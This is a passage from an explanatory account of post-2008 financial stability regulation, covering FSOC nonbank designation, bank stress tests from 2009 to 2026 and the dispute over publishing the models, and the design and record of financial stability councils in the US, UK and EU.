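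Designation can also distort competition. If FSOC designated one of four similar insurers, that insurer's costs would rise and customers might move to the other three, leaving the total risk unchanged. FSOC also says that existing regulators usually know more about a market than it does. By 2014 it had accepted part of this argument and switched from reviewing individual asset managers to studying the industry's products and activities.

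In 2013 the international Financial Stability Board named nine insurers as systemically important, using a score similar to the one for banks. It discontinued the list in 2022 in favour of a framework that monitors the whole sector as well as individual insurers, and it affirmed that choice in November 2025.

But regulating an activity requires a regulator with the power and the will to do it. FSOC can only recommend stricter rules for an activity, and the agency concerned may decline. The 2026 proposal would let FSOC ask an agency in writing what it intends to do, but would not let FSOC require the agency to act. In 2012 FSOC pressed the Securities and Exchange Commission to reform money market funds, which investors use almost like bank accounts. The Commission adopted new rules in 2014, but some of these funds had heavy withdrawals again in March 2020 and needed central bank support.

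Some dangers also exist only at the level of the firm. AIG's insurance subsidiaries each had a regulator, but the group as a whole had taken on obligations that it could not meet. A regulator looking at one product at a time could miss such a combination. FSOC argued in 2023 that it should be free to respond to a threat whatever its source, which seems right in principle, since regulating activities and designating firms address different problems. Putting activities first does little harm if the regulators act promptly, but if they don't, a dangerous firm may remain unsupervised for years while FSOC waits to see whether they will.

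### A formula compared with case-by-case judgement

The formula for banks has been much easier to keep in use. Regulators apply the same calculation to every bank in the sample, so no bank can easily complain of being singled out, and the list does not depend on a new political decision each year. Supervisors can override a score, but the Committee intends this only for exceptional cases.

A drawback of the formula is that banks change their behavior in response to its indicators. Lasting changes are welcome, since a bank that permanently reduces its derivatives has done what the surcharge is meant to encourage. Window dressing is a problem because the reduction is temporary, but using averages over the year can correct much of it. A harder problem is that the formula cannot account for a danger that none of its 13 indicators captures.

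Judging firms case by case lets regulators designate an unusual one such as GE Capital, which no formula for banks or insurers would have covered. But FSOC has to build a separate case for each firm, win a vote that includes the Treasury secretary and be ready to defend its reasoning in court. Anyone proposing to designate AI models or technology suppliers faces the same choice between a formula and judgement.

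Outsiders also cannot easily tell why FSOC has designated no nonbank under section 113 since December 2014. Perhaps no firm has met the test, as FSOC's explanation to the auditors implies, or perhaps its members have preferred to avoid another lawsuit. A countercyclical buffer of zero is similarly hard to interpret. With the G-SIB list, by contrast, anyone can check the figures and see why a bank is missing.

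FSOC could not simply adopt a score for nonbank firms. Large banks do broadly similar things and report them in similar ways, so a share of the total means roughly the same for each. Insurers, hedge funds and private lenders have no such common measure, and the FSB stopped publishing its annual list of systemically important insurers even though that list covered only one type of firm.

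## Stress tests

Supervisors use stress tests to estimate how much banks would lose in a severe hypothetical recession and whether they would stay adequately capitalised. The G-SIB surcharge does not take these losses into account, but since 2020 the test results have helped to set each large American bank's capital requirement.

### How a test works

Supervisors start with a scenario that gives a path for unemployment, house prices, interest rates and other variables over about two years. One set of models estimates a bank's losses on each type of loan under the scenario, and another estimates what the bank would still earn. Supervisors then compare the bank's lowest projected capital ratio with a pass mark.

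The example bank has £40 of mortgages, £40 of business loans, and £6 of capital against £60 of risk-weighted assets. Suppose that unemployment rises to 10% and house prices fall by 30%. The models predict that the bank will lose 4% of its mortgages and 8% of its business loans, or £4.80 in all, mostly in the first year:

| | Losses | Income before losses | Capital at the end | Capital ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
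| Start | | | £6.00 | 10% |
| Year 1 | £3.30 | £1.50 | £4.20 | 7% |
| Year 2 | £1.50 | £1.80 | £4.50 | 7.5% |

The table ignores tax and keeps risk-weighted assets at £60. The bank's lowest capital ratio is 7%, so it passes if the required minimum is 4.5%. If losses on business loans doubled, and the extra £3.20 all came in the first year, capital would drop to £1, or 1.7% of risk-weighted assets, and the bank would fail the test. It would then have to raise capital or stop paying dividends.

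### The American test of 2009

At the end of 2008, the 19 largest American banks all exceeded their minimum capital requirements, many by a wide margin. Investors did not trust the banks' capital ratios because they could not tell how much the banks would lose on mortgages. So in February 2009, the Treasury and the bank supervisors began to estimate the losses themselves.

The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) sets out the design. The 19 banks each had more than $100 billion of assets and together had two thirds of the assets in the American banking system. More than 150 supervisors, analysts and economists tested them against two scenarios:

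| | Baseline, 2009 | Baseline, 2010 | More adverse, 2009 | More adverse, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | −2.0% | 2.1% | −3.3% | 0.5% |
| Average unemployment | 8.4% | 8.8% | 8.9% | 10.3% |
| House prices | −14% | −4% | −22% | −7% |

The baseline scenario was the average of professional forecasts. Based on forecasters' past errors, the Federal Reserve estimated about a 10% chance that unemployment in 2010 would reach the figure in the more adverse scenario. Actual unemployment averaged 9.3% in 2009, higher than in either scenario, but house prices fell much less than in both.

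Supervisors gave the banks a range of loss rates for each type of loan, such as 18–20% for credit cards in the more adverse scenario. Each bank projected its own losses and could depart from the range if it had evidence. Supervisors then checked the projections against their own estimates. The final figures implied that banks would lose 9.1% of their loans in two years, more than in any two years since 1920, including the early 1930s. The scenario also assumed that every type of loan would go bad at once, which the OCC's *SCAP More Adverse Scenario Historic Comparison* (2009) describes as unprecedented. (The OCC, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.)

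There were two pass marks for the end of 2010. A bank needed common equity of 4% of risk-weighted assets, and 6% of tier 1 capital, a wider measure that includes some preferred shares. A second paper with the same title, in which the Federal Reserve (2009) published the results on 7 May, gives these totals:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Losses in 2009 and 2010 | $600 billion |
| Income and reserves available to absorb them | $363 billion |
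| Capital shortfall, based on end-2008 figures | $185 billion |
| Reduction from banks' actions and earnings since then | $110 billion |
| Remaining shortfall | $75 billion |

Ten of the 19 banks were short of capital. Nearly all of them had enough tier 1 capital in total but too little common equity. They had a month to write a plan and six months to carry it out.

Supervisors normally keep their examinations confidential, but this time they published each bank's estimated losses and shortfall. Naming a weak bank can start a run on it. The Treasury had reduced this risk by promising, before anyone knew the results, to provide capital to eligible banks that could not raise it privately. Creditors of a bank with a shortfall therefore had good reason to expect that someone would fill it.

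Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, reports that nine of the ten banks raised private money by the deadline. Bank shares recovered, and the cost of insuring against large banks' defaults returned to its level before the worst of the crisis. Michael Barr, now a Federal Reserve governor, worked at the Treasury at the time and credits the test with much of the recovery. But the government was also guaranteeing bank debt, the Federal Reserve was lending on a huge scale, and the recession ended that summer, so nobody can say how much the test contributed on its own.

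### The European tests of 2010 and 2011

European supervisors published the results of their own test of 91 banks in July 2010. Seven banks failed, with a combined shortfall of only €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. Four months later Ireland asked the European Union and the IMF for a rescue, largely because of its banks, and the state took control of Allied Irish in December. A tougher test by the Irish central bank in March 2011 found that four Irish banks needed €24 billion.

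In July 2011 the new European Banking Authority tested 90 banks and failed eight, with a total shortfall of €2.5 billion. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed, with a projected capital ratio of 10.4% against a pass mark of 5%. In October it ran out of short-term funding, and the Belgian, French and Luxembourg governments had to break it up and guarantee its debts. The test assessed only capital, so it gave little warning that lenders might stop renewing their loans to Dexia.

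Both tests also left out what investors feared most, a default by a government such as Greece. European leaders were insisting that no government would default, so supervisors would have contradicted them by assuming one. The 2010 test counted falls in the price of government bonds only if a bank intended to trade them, and banks kept most of theirs outside their trading portfolios. In a separate exercise in December 2011, the European Banking Authority valued government bonds at market prices, required a capital ratio of 9%, and found a shortfall of about €115 billion.

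Europe also lacked a credible source of money to recapitalize its banks. National supervisors did much of the work of testing their own banks, and each government would have had to pay for the shortfalls its supervisors found. A large shortfall at Irish or Spanish banks would have raised new doubts about the Irish or Spanish government's finances. Supervisors therefore had a reason to find small shortfalls, and investors knew it. In the United States, the government that ordered the test could afford to cover any shortfall.

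The outcomes may also have differed because the American economy was about to recover while the euro area's debt crisis was about to get worse. But the money and the choice of scenario explain why investors dismissed the European results almost immediately. The 2011 test was still useful in one way, because supervisors published thousands of figures for each bank, including its government bond holdings, and analysts could apply their own assumptions about default to them.

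### From an emergency exercise to a capital requirement

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve to run regular stress tests. From 2011, the Federal Reserve combined these tests with a review of large banks' capital plans. It could block a bank's dividends and share buybacks if the bank did badly in the test or planned poorly.

The annual tests differed from the 2009 exercise in two ways. The Federal Reserve began to project most losses with its own models, using detailed data from the banks. It also began to base the scenario on past recessions instead of a worsened version of current forecasts. Unemployment in the scenario normally has to peak at 10% or more, so it rises by at least six percentage points from a starting rate of 4%, but by as little as three from 7%. This makes the test harder in good times, when borrowers look safest, as Crockett wanted capital requirements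 in general to be.

Banks complained that the results were hard to predict and that the reviews were separate from ordinary capital rules. In 2020 the Federal Reserve responded with the stress capital buffer. Its formula appears in the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025):

*stress capital buffer = starting CET1 ratio − lowest projected CET1 ratio + four quarters of planned dividends*

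Dividends are measured as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, and the buffer must be at least 2.5%. If the example bank plans to pay £0.30 in dividends, or 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets, its buffer is 10% − 7% + 0.5%, or 3.5%. Adding the minimum of 4.5% gives a requirement of 8%, or £4.80, so the bank has £1.20 to spare. A G-SIB would also have to meet its surcharge. As with the countercyclical buffer, banks that fall short face limits on payouts and bonuses, according to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*.

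The buffer replaced the fixed 2.5% conservation buffer for these banks. At the same time, the Federal Reserve gave up its power to object to a capital plan because of poor planning. A bank's stress test result now fed directly into a binding requirement. Barr thinks this may have made the exercise less valuable, since the Federal Reserve could no longer consider a bank's unusual features as fully.

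### The 2026 results

In June 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) reported that the 32 banks it had tested would lose nearly $708 billion in the severe scenario, in which unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by 30%, commercial property prices by 39% and share prices by 58%. About $200 billion of the losses come from credit cards and $160 billion from business loans (Federal Reserve press release, 2026). The banks' combined CET1 ratio falls from 12.8% to 11.2% and recovers to 12.7% by early 2028. Every bank stays above the 4.5% minimum.

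The fall was smaller than in 2025 (1.8 points) or 2024 (2.8 points), even though banks' loans had grown by about 10% in a year and projected loan losses were higher. But the banks' recent income had also grown, and the models project more income in a recession for banks that earned more just before it. Interest rates fell less in this scenario, which raised projected income further. A profitable year can therefore make the next hypothetical recession look milder, and the minimum peak for unemployment only partly offsets this.

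The results did not change any bank's capital requirement. The Federal Reserve (2026) had decided in February to keep the existing buffers until 2027 so it could first revise its models in response to public comments. Barr voted against the decision. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (Barr, 2026), he called the existing buffers outdated and said changes to the models had made the test less severe.

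### What the tests leave out

Scenarios based on past recessions prepare banks for similar recessions. In the standard American scenario, unemployment rises while inflation and interest rates fall. Some annual tests in the mid-2010s included a second scenario with sharply rising rates, but in the years just before 2023 the tests relied on scenarios with low or falling rates. They therefore did not show how banks would cope with a rise in rates like the one that preceded the 2023 bank failures. The Federal Reserve has since run additional scenarios, including one that combines recession with inflation and another in which large nonbanks fail, but these do not affect capital requirements.

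Banks also learn which positions improve their test results. Barr gives the example of the "macro hedge", a short-term contract that pays out in a deep recession like the one in the scenario. Suppose the example bank buys a three-month option that would pay £1.20 if share prices halved. The option costs little because investors think such a fall is very unlikely. In the test, the payout raises the bank's lowest capital ratio from 7% to 9%, which reduces its buffer from 3.5% to the 2.5% floor. But if a real recession develops over a year, the option may expire before shares have fallen far, and a new one will be much more expensive. Barr reports that such hedges reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars before supervisors dealt with them.

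A shared test can also make banks more alike. If the Federal Reserve's model underestimates the risk of one kind of loan, every bank has a reason to make more of those loans, and all of them will lose money together if the loans go bad. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, warns of a "model monoculture", in which banks also neglect their own methods of measuring risk. Borio had argued that common exposures of this kind caused the costliest crises, so stress tests could add to the systemic risk they are meant to reduce.

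The most basic omission is feedback between firms. The test applies one scenario to every bank and calculates each bank's losses as if the others did nothing. The example bank's ratio of 7% assumes that no other bank sells loans in a hurry or stops lending to its rivals. For banks with large trading or custody businesses, the American test adds the default of their biggest counterparty, but it does not follow the chain of losses any further. Barr acknowledges that the test leaves out contagion, and argues that the other assumptions should be pessimistic to compensate. Pessimistic assumptions make the total more cautious, but they do not show where the trouble would spread.

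### The Bank of England's system-wide exercise

The Bank of England tried to study this feedback directly. Its system-wide exploratory scenario, which began in June 2023, involved about 50 firms, including banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and asset managers. In the scenario, interest rates and asset prices moved sharply over ten days.

Each firm first explained what it would do, including which assets it would sell and where it would try to borrow. The Bank then compared the answers, worked out how the firms' combined actions would affect the markets, and asked the firms to respond again. For example, a fund might plan to borrow from its usual bank while that bank planned to stop lending to funds. An ordinary stress test would miss this conflict because it would not include the fund.

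The Bank's final report, in November 2024, described several such mismatches. Banks were less willing to lend against securities than many nonbanks expected. Funds wanted to sell more sterling corporate bonds than buyers would take, which nearly stopped that market from functioning. The market for British government bonds held up better, partly because pension funds had built larger reserves after its 2022 crisis.

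The exercise had no pass mark and set no capital requirements, so firms had less reason to hide weaknesses. But its findings depended on firms' predictions of their own actions, which might differ in a real panic. It also took nearly 18 months, so supervisors could not easily repeat it every year. The Bank began a second exercise, on private credit and private equity, in December 2025.

### The dispute over publishing the models

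The Federal Reserve had long published its scenarios and a general account of its models, but not the models' full details. In December 2024 bank trade associations sued, arguing that the public should be able to comment on the scenarios and models before the Federal Reserve used them to set requirements. The Federal Reserve announced the same month that it would seek such comments and issued detailed proposals in 2025.

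The Federal Reserve adopted its stress test reforms on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Every year it will publish the scenarios and any important changes to the models for comment. Starting in 2028, it will also average each bank's results over two years, according to a Chinese news report (Bao (鲍), *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). The Federal Reserve expects the changes to halve the year-to-year movement in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level.

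Averaging makes the requirement steadier but slower to respond. The falls in the combined ratio were 2.8 points in 2024, 1.8 in 2025 and 1.6 in 2026. The two-year average would have been 2.3 in 2025 and 1.7 in 2026. If a bank suddenly takes on much riskier loans, its average will show only half of the effect in the first year.

The main argument for publishing the models is accountability. A stress capital buffer can cost a bank billions of dollars, and a bank that cannot see the model has no good way to show that the model is wrong. ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, criticized the tests for limited transparency, unreasonable volatility and the lack of a meaningful way to appeal. (Its publisher, the American Bankers Association, was one of the plaintiffs.) The Federal Reserve also argued that banks could plan better,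 and perhaps lend more, if they knew how much capital each line of business would require. Outside experts may also find mistakes in the published models.

Barr, who cast the only vote against the changes, compared full disclosure to handing out exam questions in advance. Banks could buy more of the assets whose risk the model underestimates and keep less spare capital as protection against a surprising result. He expected the comments to push requirements down over time, because banks would object to assumptions that were too harsh but not to those that were too lenient. Independent economists could point out the lenient ones, but they have far less money at stake.

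Three of the proposed changes, to the models for credit, trading and operational losses, would have raised projected capital in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or $115 billion. According to the proposal, a new income model would largely offset this increase. Barr also doubted that the offset would last, because the new model would rely partly on banks' own estimates.

Supervisors say they will guard against gaming by monitoring changes in banks' portfolios and acting if capital looks too low, according to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers. They did eventually deal with the macro hedges. But this approach relies again on supervisors' judgement, which publication was supposed to make less important. An objection to one bank's portfolio could also lead to another lawsuit.

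Window dressing by G-SIBs supports Barr's prediction that banks will respond to published models. It is less clear that this response will do more damage than secrecy. In 2009 the supervisors published the scenario before the results, but they tested balance sheets from the end of 2008, which banks could no longer change. An annual test can also use balance sheets that predate the scenario's publication, to prevent banks from tailoring their assets to it. This offers less protection against gaming the models, because they change little from year to year.

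Barr's alternative is to separate the test from the capital requirement. Banks would have a fixed buffer, higher for those with large trading businesses. Supervisors could vary the scenarios freely and keep the models confidential, but would still publish each bank's results. Christopher Appel of Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, made a similar suggestion after the September vote, according to Bao. But a fixed buffer would match each bank's risks less closely, so a bank with safer loans could face the same requirement as one with riskier loans.

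## Financial stability councils in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union

Most of the tools described so far need someone to decide when to use them. After 2008 many governments set up financial stability councils, which are national committees of the kind White had proposed. They usually include the central bank, the financial regulators and the finance ministry. Edge and Liang (2020), in *Financial Stability Governance and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers*, counted 47 councils in 58 countries in 2017, up from 12 before the crisis.

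### Three designs

The American Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) brings together agency heads, each of whom runs a separate agency under its own laws. The British Financial Policy Committee (FPC) is part of the Bank of England, but five of its members come from outside the Bank and the regulators. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) is much larger, and national central bank governors cast most of the votes.

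| | FSOC | FPC | ESRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting members | Nine agency heads and an independent insurance expert | Six Bank of England officials, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority and five outside members | Fewer than 40, including 27 national central bank governors |
| Chair | Treasury secretary | Governor of the Bank of England | President of the ECB |
| Legal objective | Identify risks to financial stability, promote market discipline, respond to emerging threats | Remove or reduce systemic risks and, second to that, support the government's economic policy | Prevent or reduce systemic risks in the EU |
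| Binding powers | Designate nonbanks and payment and clearing firms | Set the countercyclical buffer; direct regulators on leverage, some capital requirements and mortgage limits | None |
| Recommendations | Financial regulators must adopt them or explain why not | To anyone; the two main regulators must comply or explain | EU bodies, governments and national authorities must act or explain |
| Data | From member agencies and the Office of Financial Research, which can subpoena firms | From the Bank's own supervisors and the Financial Conduct Authority | Mostly aggregated data from EU and national authorities |
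| Accountability | Annual report and testimony to Congress | Published record of each policy meeting, two reports a year, parliamentary hearings | Annual report and hearings in the European Parliament |

The FPC has the strongest powers of the three. It can give legally binding directions to the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates markets and firms' treatment of customers, and to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. FSOC cannot give its members orders.

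### FSOC and the money market funds

A money market fund invests its customers' cash in short-term debt and traditionally lets them redeem each share for $1 on any day. Suppose a fund with 100 shares and $100 of assets loses $1. If the owners of 50 shares withdraw first, they take $50 and leave $49 for the other 50 shares, or 98 cents each. Even a small loss therefore gives every investor a reason to withdraw early. In September 2008, one fund lost money on Lehman Brothers' debt, investors withdrew about $300 billion from similar funds within days, and the Treasury had to guarantee the funds to stop the run.

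The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates these funds. In August 2012 its chair, Mary Schapiro, dropped a plan for stricter rules because three of the five commissioners opposed it. In November FSOC published a draft recommendation with three options for the SEC:

- let the price of a share move with the value of the fund's assets
- require a capital buffer of up to 1%, and hold back 3% of a large investor's money for 30 days after a withdrawal
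- require a capital buffer of 3%, possibly with other safeguards

If FSOC had made the recommendation final, the SEC would have had to adopt the standards or similar ones, or explain in writing why it would not. Instead, the SEC issued its own proposal in June 2013. In July 2014 it voted three to two to require a floating share price at some funds for institutional investors. It also let funds charge fees on withdrawals or suspend them when liquid assets ran short. FSOC never issued a final recommendation.

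FSOC's pressure probably helped revive the reform, though the SEC also had a new chair and some new commissioners by then. James (2023) argues in *Tamers of Finance* that when financial regulation attracts little political attention, conflict between regulators with different aims tends to make the rules stricter. The episode fits that argument, since FSOC gave bank regulators a way to press a securities regulator that was less worried about systemic risk.

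But the SEC still chose the remedy, and it left out the capital buffers. A fund's power to suspend withdrawals also gave investors a new reason to take their money out early, before the fund could use it. The SEC abolished that power in 2023, after heavy withdrawals in March 2020.

### The FPC's mortgage limit

In June 2014, when British house prices were rising by about 10% a year, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) recommended that loans of 4.5 times the borrower's income or more make up no more than 15% of the number of new mortgages a lender issues. For a household earning £40,000, that means a loan of £180,000 or more.

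The FPC worried more about how heavily indebted households behave in a recession than about banks' losses on the mortgages. These households tend to cut spending sharply to keep up with repayments, which deepens the recession for everyone else. Limiting the share of large loans, rather than banning them, still lets banks make some to people with good prospects, such as junior doctors.

Only about a tenth of new mortgages were that large in 2014, so the limit did not immediately restrict most lenders. The FPC described it as insurance against looser lending later. The limit was easier to introduce because few borrowers would lose a loan straight away.

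The FPC did not receive the power to give directions on mortgages until 2015, but the regulators accepted the recommendation, and their rules took effect in October 2014. The Governor chairs both the FPC and the committee in charge of the Prudential Regulation Authority, which makes a refusal unlikely, whereas FSOC's chair had no such influence over the SEC.

The FPC has since relaxed its mortgage rules. In 2022 it withdrew a companion measure under which lenders checked that borrowers could cope with an interest rate three percentage points higher. In July 2025 it recommended letting individual lenders exceed the 15% limit as long as the total for all lenders stayed within it. Lenders had been staying well below the limit to avoid breaching it by accident, so the total was below 10%.

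The change follows from the FPC's concern with total household debt, regardless of which bank makes the loans. It also came while the government was pressing regulators to do more for economic growth, and later that year the FPC lowered its benchmark for bank capital too. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much this pressure influenced either decision.

### The ESRB's housing recommendations

The ESRB publicly warned Austria about its housing market in 2016 and Germany in 2019. House prices and mortgage lending kept rising quickly in both countries, and in December 2021 the ESRB issued recommendations to both. It asked Austria to replace its voluntary guidance for mortgage lenders with binding limits. It asked Germany to limit loans relative to property values, make banks more resilient to mortgage losses, and pass a law allowing limits based on borrowers' incomes.

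Austria did most of what the ESRB wanted. From August 2022, its rules normally limited mortgages to 90% of the property's value and 35 years, and repayments to 40% of the borrower's income. The rules expired in June 2025, after the Austrian supervisor judged that the risk had fallen.

Germany complied only in part. From February 2023, it required banks to hold a countercyclical buffer of 0.75% and an extra 2% buffer for loans secured on homes. But it did not limit loans relative to property values, and by 2025 it still had no law allowing limits based on borrowers' income.

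The Austrian limits took effect almost six years after the first warning. By then the ECB had begun to raise interest rates, and house prices soon fell in both countries. The measures may have made banks and borrowers safer, but they came too late to restrain the boom.

A country can also decline to follow an ESRB recommendation. In 2019 the ESRB recommended that the Netherlands lower its mortgage limit from 100% of a home's value, but the Dutch government left it unchanged. The ESRB grades each country's response and can publicly criticise a poor explanation, but it cannot impose a penalty.

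### Inaction bias and the remedies for it

In all three cases, the authorities either saw the danger well before they acted or had only just begun to act when lending was already growing fast. The delays fit the inaction bias White had warned about, which arises because the drawbacks of acting are easier to see than the benefits.

Suppose a mortgage limit reduces the chance of a crisis over the next ten years from 20% to 15%. Out of 100 countries in the same position, 80 would avoid a crisis even without the limit, and 15 would have one despite it. The limit would prevent a crisis in the other five, but nobody could tell those five from the 80. In all 100, some people would be unable to get the mortgage they want and would know that the limit was the reason.

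Edge and Liang add that a council has no simple measure of success. A central bank that raises interest rates, by contrast, can later show that inflation fell. Regulators have tried several remedies.

**Published indicators**, such as the buffer guide and the sets of risk indicators from the FPC and ESRB, make it harder to ignore a boom. But authorities do not seem to closely follow the main one, the buffer guide, which is based on the credit-to-GDP gap. The later version of *Financial Stability Committees and the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (Edge and Liang, 2022) found that faster credit growth made countries substantially more likely to raise the buffer, while the credit-to-GDP gap had no significant effect.

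**Fixed meeting dates** put the question on the agenda even when nobody wants to raise it. American law requires FSOC to meet at least once a quarter, according to Mondo Visione's *U.S. Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting* (2026), and the FPC and ESRB also meet at least four times a year. But a meeting does not have to produce a decision. FSOC continued to meet during the years when its committee on nonbank designations did not meet.

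**Duties to explain** require authorities to defend inaction. They work best when the explanation would be embarrassing. The SEC would have had trouble justifying a refusal because it had just abandoned a reform that its own chair supported. The Dutch government, by contrast, could defend its mortgage limit as a way to help first-time buyers.

Independence is meant to protect regulators from politicians who want a boom to last until the next election. The IMF has recommended a leading role for central banks partly for this reason. But mortgage limits determine who can buy a home, and Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, has argued that elected politicians should make decisions with such large effects on particular groups. A central bank that makes these decisions may also attract political attacks that endanger its independence in setting interest rates.

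### Which councils use their tools

Edge and Liang tested whether a council's design affects what it does. They grouped the 47 councils by four features: a basis in law, a designated chair, voting and tools. A tool could be a direct power, a "comply or explain" power or a formal role in advising on the countercyclical buffer. Only 13 councils had all four features, and only two of those could set the buffer themselves. Another 13 formed the weakest group, in which most councils had no legal basis and few voted.

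Of the 55 countries with a framework for using the buffer, 14 set it above zero between 2015 and May 2019. After allowing for economic conditions, they found that countries with the strongest councils were three times as likely to use the buffer as those with the weakest. Decisions in the countries with the strongest councils also responded more to credit growth, which suggests that these countries were using the buffer for its intended purpose.

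Smaller councils were more likely to use the buffer than larger ones. Countries whose councils had four or more agencies were less likely to use it than countries that gave one agency the whole job. Adding members to a council can therefore make action less likely, presumably because more agencies have to agree.

When the council or the finance ministry set the buffer, or the council had a formal advisory role, the probability of using it was about 45% to 50%. This was three times the probability when a bank regulator decided, including a central bank that supervises banks. This result is less expected, and it is evidence against the view that keeping politicians out is enough to overcome inaction bias. Edge and Liang suggest that bank regulators are used to assessing individual banks, while a new authority has to set up a process for assessing the whole system.

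These are correlations in a small sample. A severe crisis in 2008 might have led a country both to create a strong council and to use the buffer. Edge and Liang controlled for the severity of each country's banking crisis, and the differences remained. The countries with the strongest and weakest councils were also similar, with high incomes and large financial sectors. But the council set the buffer directly in only two countries, and the government set it in four, so a few countries could account for much of the result. The study also covers a period without a major crisis, and it doesn't assess whether countries' decisions about using the buffer were right.

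Council design made no difference to the surcharges on systemically important banks. This result supports the main finding, because the Basel Committee prescribes those surcharges in detail and leaves councils little to decide.

Most governments did not choose the stronger design. Brookings' *Who is in charge of financial stability* reports that earlier work by the same two economists concluded that councils seemed to exist more to share information than to act. One explanation is that politicians created them to show angry voters that something had changed. FSOC has features of both designs. It has a legal basis, a chair, a vote and the power to demand explanations, but it also has ten voting members, and the Federal Reserve sets the American buffer.

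### FSOC's change of purpose

Because the Treasury secretary chairs FSOC, its priorities can change with the administration. The agenda for its September 2025 meeting included votes to close two committees on climate risk (Mondo Visione, *US Financial Stability Oversight Council To Meet September 10*, 2025). In December the current secretary, Scott Bessent, announced a broader change in the opening letter of FSOC's *2025 Annual Report* (2025).

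Bessent pointed out that the Dodd-Frank Act never defined "financial stability". He argued that stability depends on economic growth, because when incomes rise, debts shrink relative to them and borrowers are more likely to repay. He wrote that regulators usually assess the cost of one rule at a time and rarely consider what all the rules together cost the economy. FSOC would therefore look for rules that impose "undue burdens" as well as risks in markets. Its proposed guidance on nonbank designation follows the same approach.

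Bessent (2026) also complained to the Senate banking committee that FSOC's earlier reports described nearly every major market and financial sector as a vulnerability. The complaint is reasonable, since a list that includes almost everything gives regulators little help in deciding what to do first. The new report concentrates on four areas: the market for government bonds, cyberattacks, bank regulation and AI. All the members who voted approved it, according to the Treasury Department (2025).

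FSOC set up three working groups, on market resilience, household resilience and AI, and began separate work on preparing for crises. The AI group looks for ways AI could strengthen the financial system, finds uses for it within the regulatory agencies, asks firms which rules hold back its adoption, and monitors the risks. The Treasury Department's *READOUT* (2026) records that FSOC and the Treasury had held four meetings on AI with private firms by July 2026. In October, Bessent rejected the idea that the boom in AI investment was itself a systemic risk, according to Hedgeweek's *Bessent dismisses systemic AI risks at private hedge fund investor gathering* (2026).

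Critics see the new emphasis as a way to loosen regulation. The consultancy Rosa & Roubini described a shift toward deregulation and a growing reliance on responding to problems after they appear, and questioned how resilient the system would be in a future crisis. The growth argument is also incomplete, because growth does not reduce the burden of debt if borrowing grows faster, as it did in Britain before 2008.

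Like FSOC, the FPC has a duty to consider growth, but British law makes growth secondary to stability, so the FPC knows which comes first when they conflict. FSOC now treats obstacles to growth as threats to stability, which leaves it without a clear ranking. A member who opposes a new safeguard can argue that the safeguard is the greater risk.

### The Office of Financial Research

FSOC has only about 30 staff of its own and relies on the Office of Financial Research (OFR), which Congress created in 2010 because officials had lacked data during the crisis. Both have shrunk, as these figures from the Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027* and the Office of Financial Research's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027* show:

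| Fiscal year | FSOC spending | FSOC staff | OFR spending | OFR staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $5.0 million | 14 | $70.5 million | 111 |
| 2024 | $11.3 million | 36 | $119.1 million | 162 |
| 2025 | $10.8 million | 33 | $100.5 million | 189 |
| 2026 (estimate) | $10.3 million | 30 | $85.5 million | 72 |
| 2027 (estimate) | $10.5 million | 30 | $62.0 million | 72 |

In September 2026 FSOC approved a budget of $9.3 million for 2027, which is less than this estimate (*Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring* (2026)). That is 37% less than the budget it approved for 2025, but almost twice what it spent in 2021. The OFR's cuts are much deeper and take its staff well below the 2021 level.

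The Treasury says it wants maximum efficiency and can provide support services to the OFR centrally. Republicans in Congress have long argued that the office duplicates work done elsewhere and that nobody properly oversees the fees that fund it. In 2025 they tried to eliminate most of its funding through a budget bill, but the Senate parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in the bill.

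More than 50 former officials, academics and business leaders, including the former Federal Reserve chairs Ben Bernanke and Janet Yellen, wrote to Congress in June 2025 to defend the OFR. Brookings' *What is the Office of Financial Research?* quotes their warning that closing it would weaken the country's ability to keep the financial system stable. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the layoffs a gift to Wall Street, according to Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis* (2026). Fees on large financial firms fund the OFR, so the cuts save those firms money and do not reduce the government's deficit.

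The strongest evidence against the charge of duplication is the OFR's work on repo, short-term loans secured by bonds or other securities. Regulators could already see about $7 trillion of these loans. The OFR began collecting data on a part of the market where lenders and borrowers deal directly, which added more than $5 trillion that no regulator had been able to track. Hedge funds and securities dealers borrow heavily in this market, so it is an obvious place for a margin spiral to start.

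The OFR will keep its data and research centres, as the law requires, but is cutting the data centre's staff from 29 to 10 and the research centre's from 40 to 24. The office reported that it answered all of FSOC's research requests on time in 2025, but it still had the equivalent of 189 full-time staff that year, so this is weak evidence of how it will manage now. In January 2026 Representative Bill Foster introduced a bill to set minimum budgets and staffing for FSOC and the OFR. The bill has made no progress since, according to congress.wiki's *Enhancing Financial Stability Research and Oversight Act* (2026).

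## The Treasury market turmoil of March 2020

The pandemic closed much of the world economy in early 2020 and was the first severe test of the post-2008 rules. Banks came through it well, but the market for Treasuries, which are US government bonds, almost stopped working. The Federal Reserve bought more than $1 trillion of them by the end of March.

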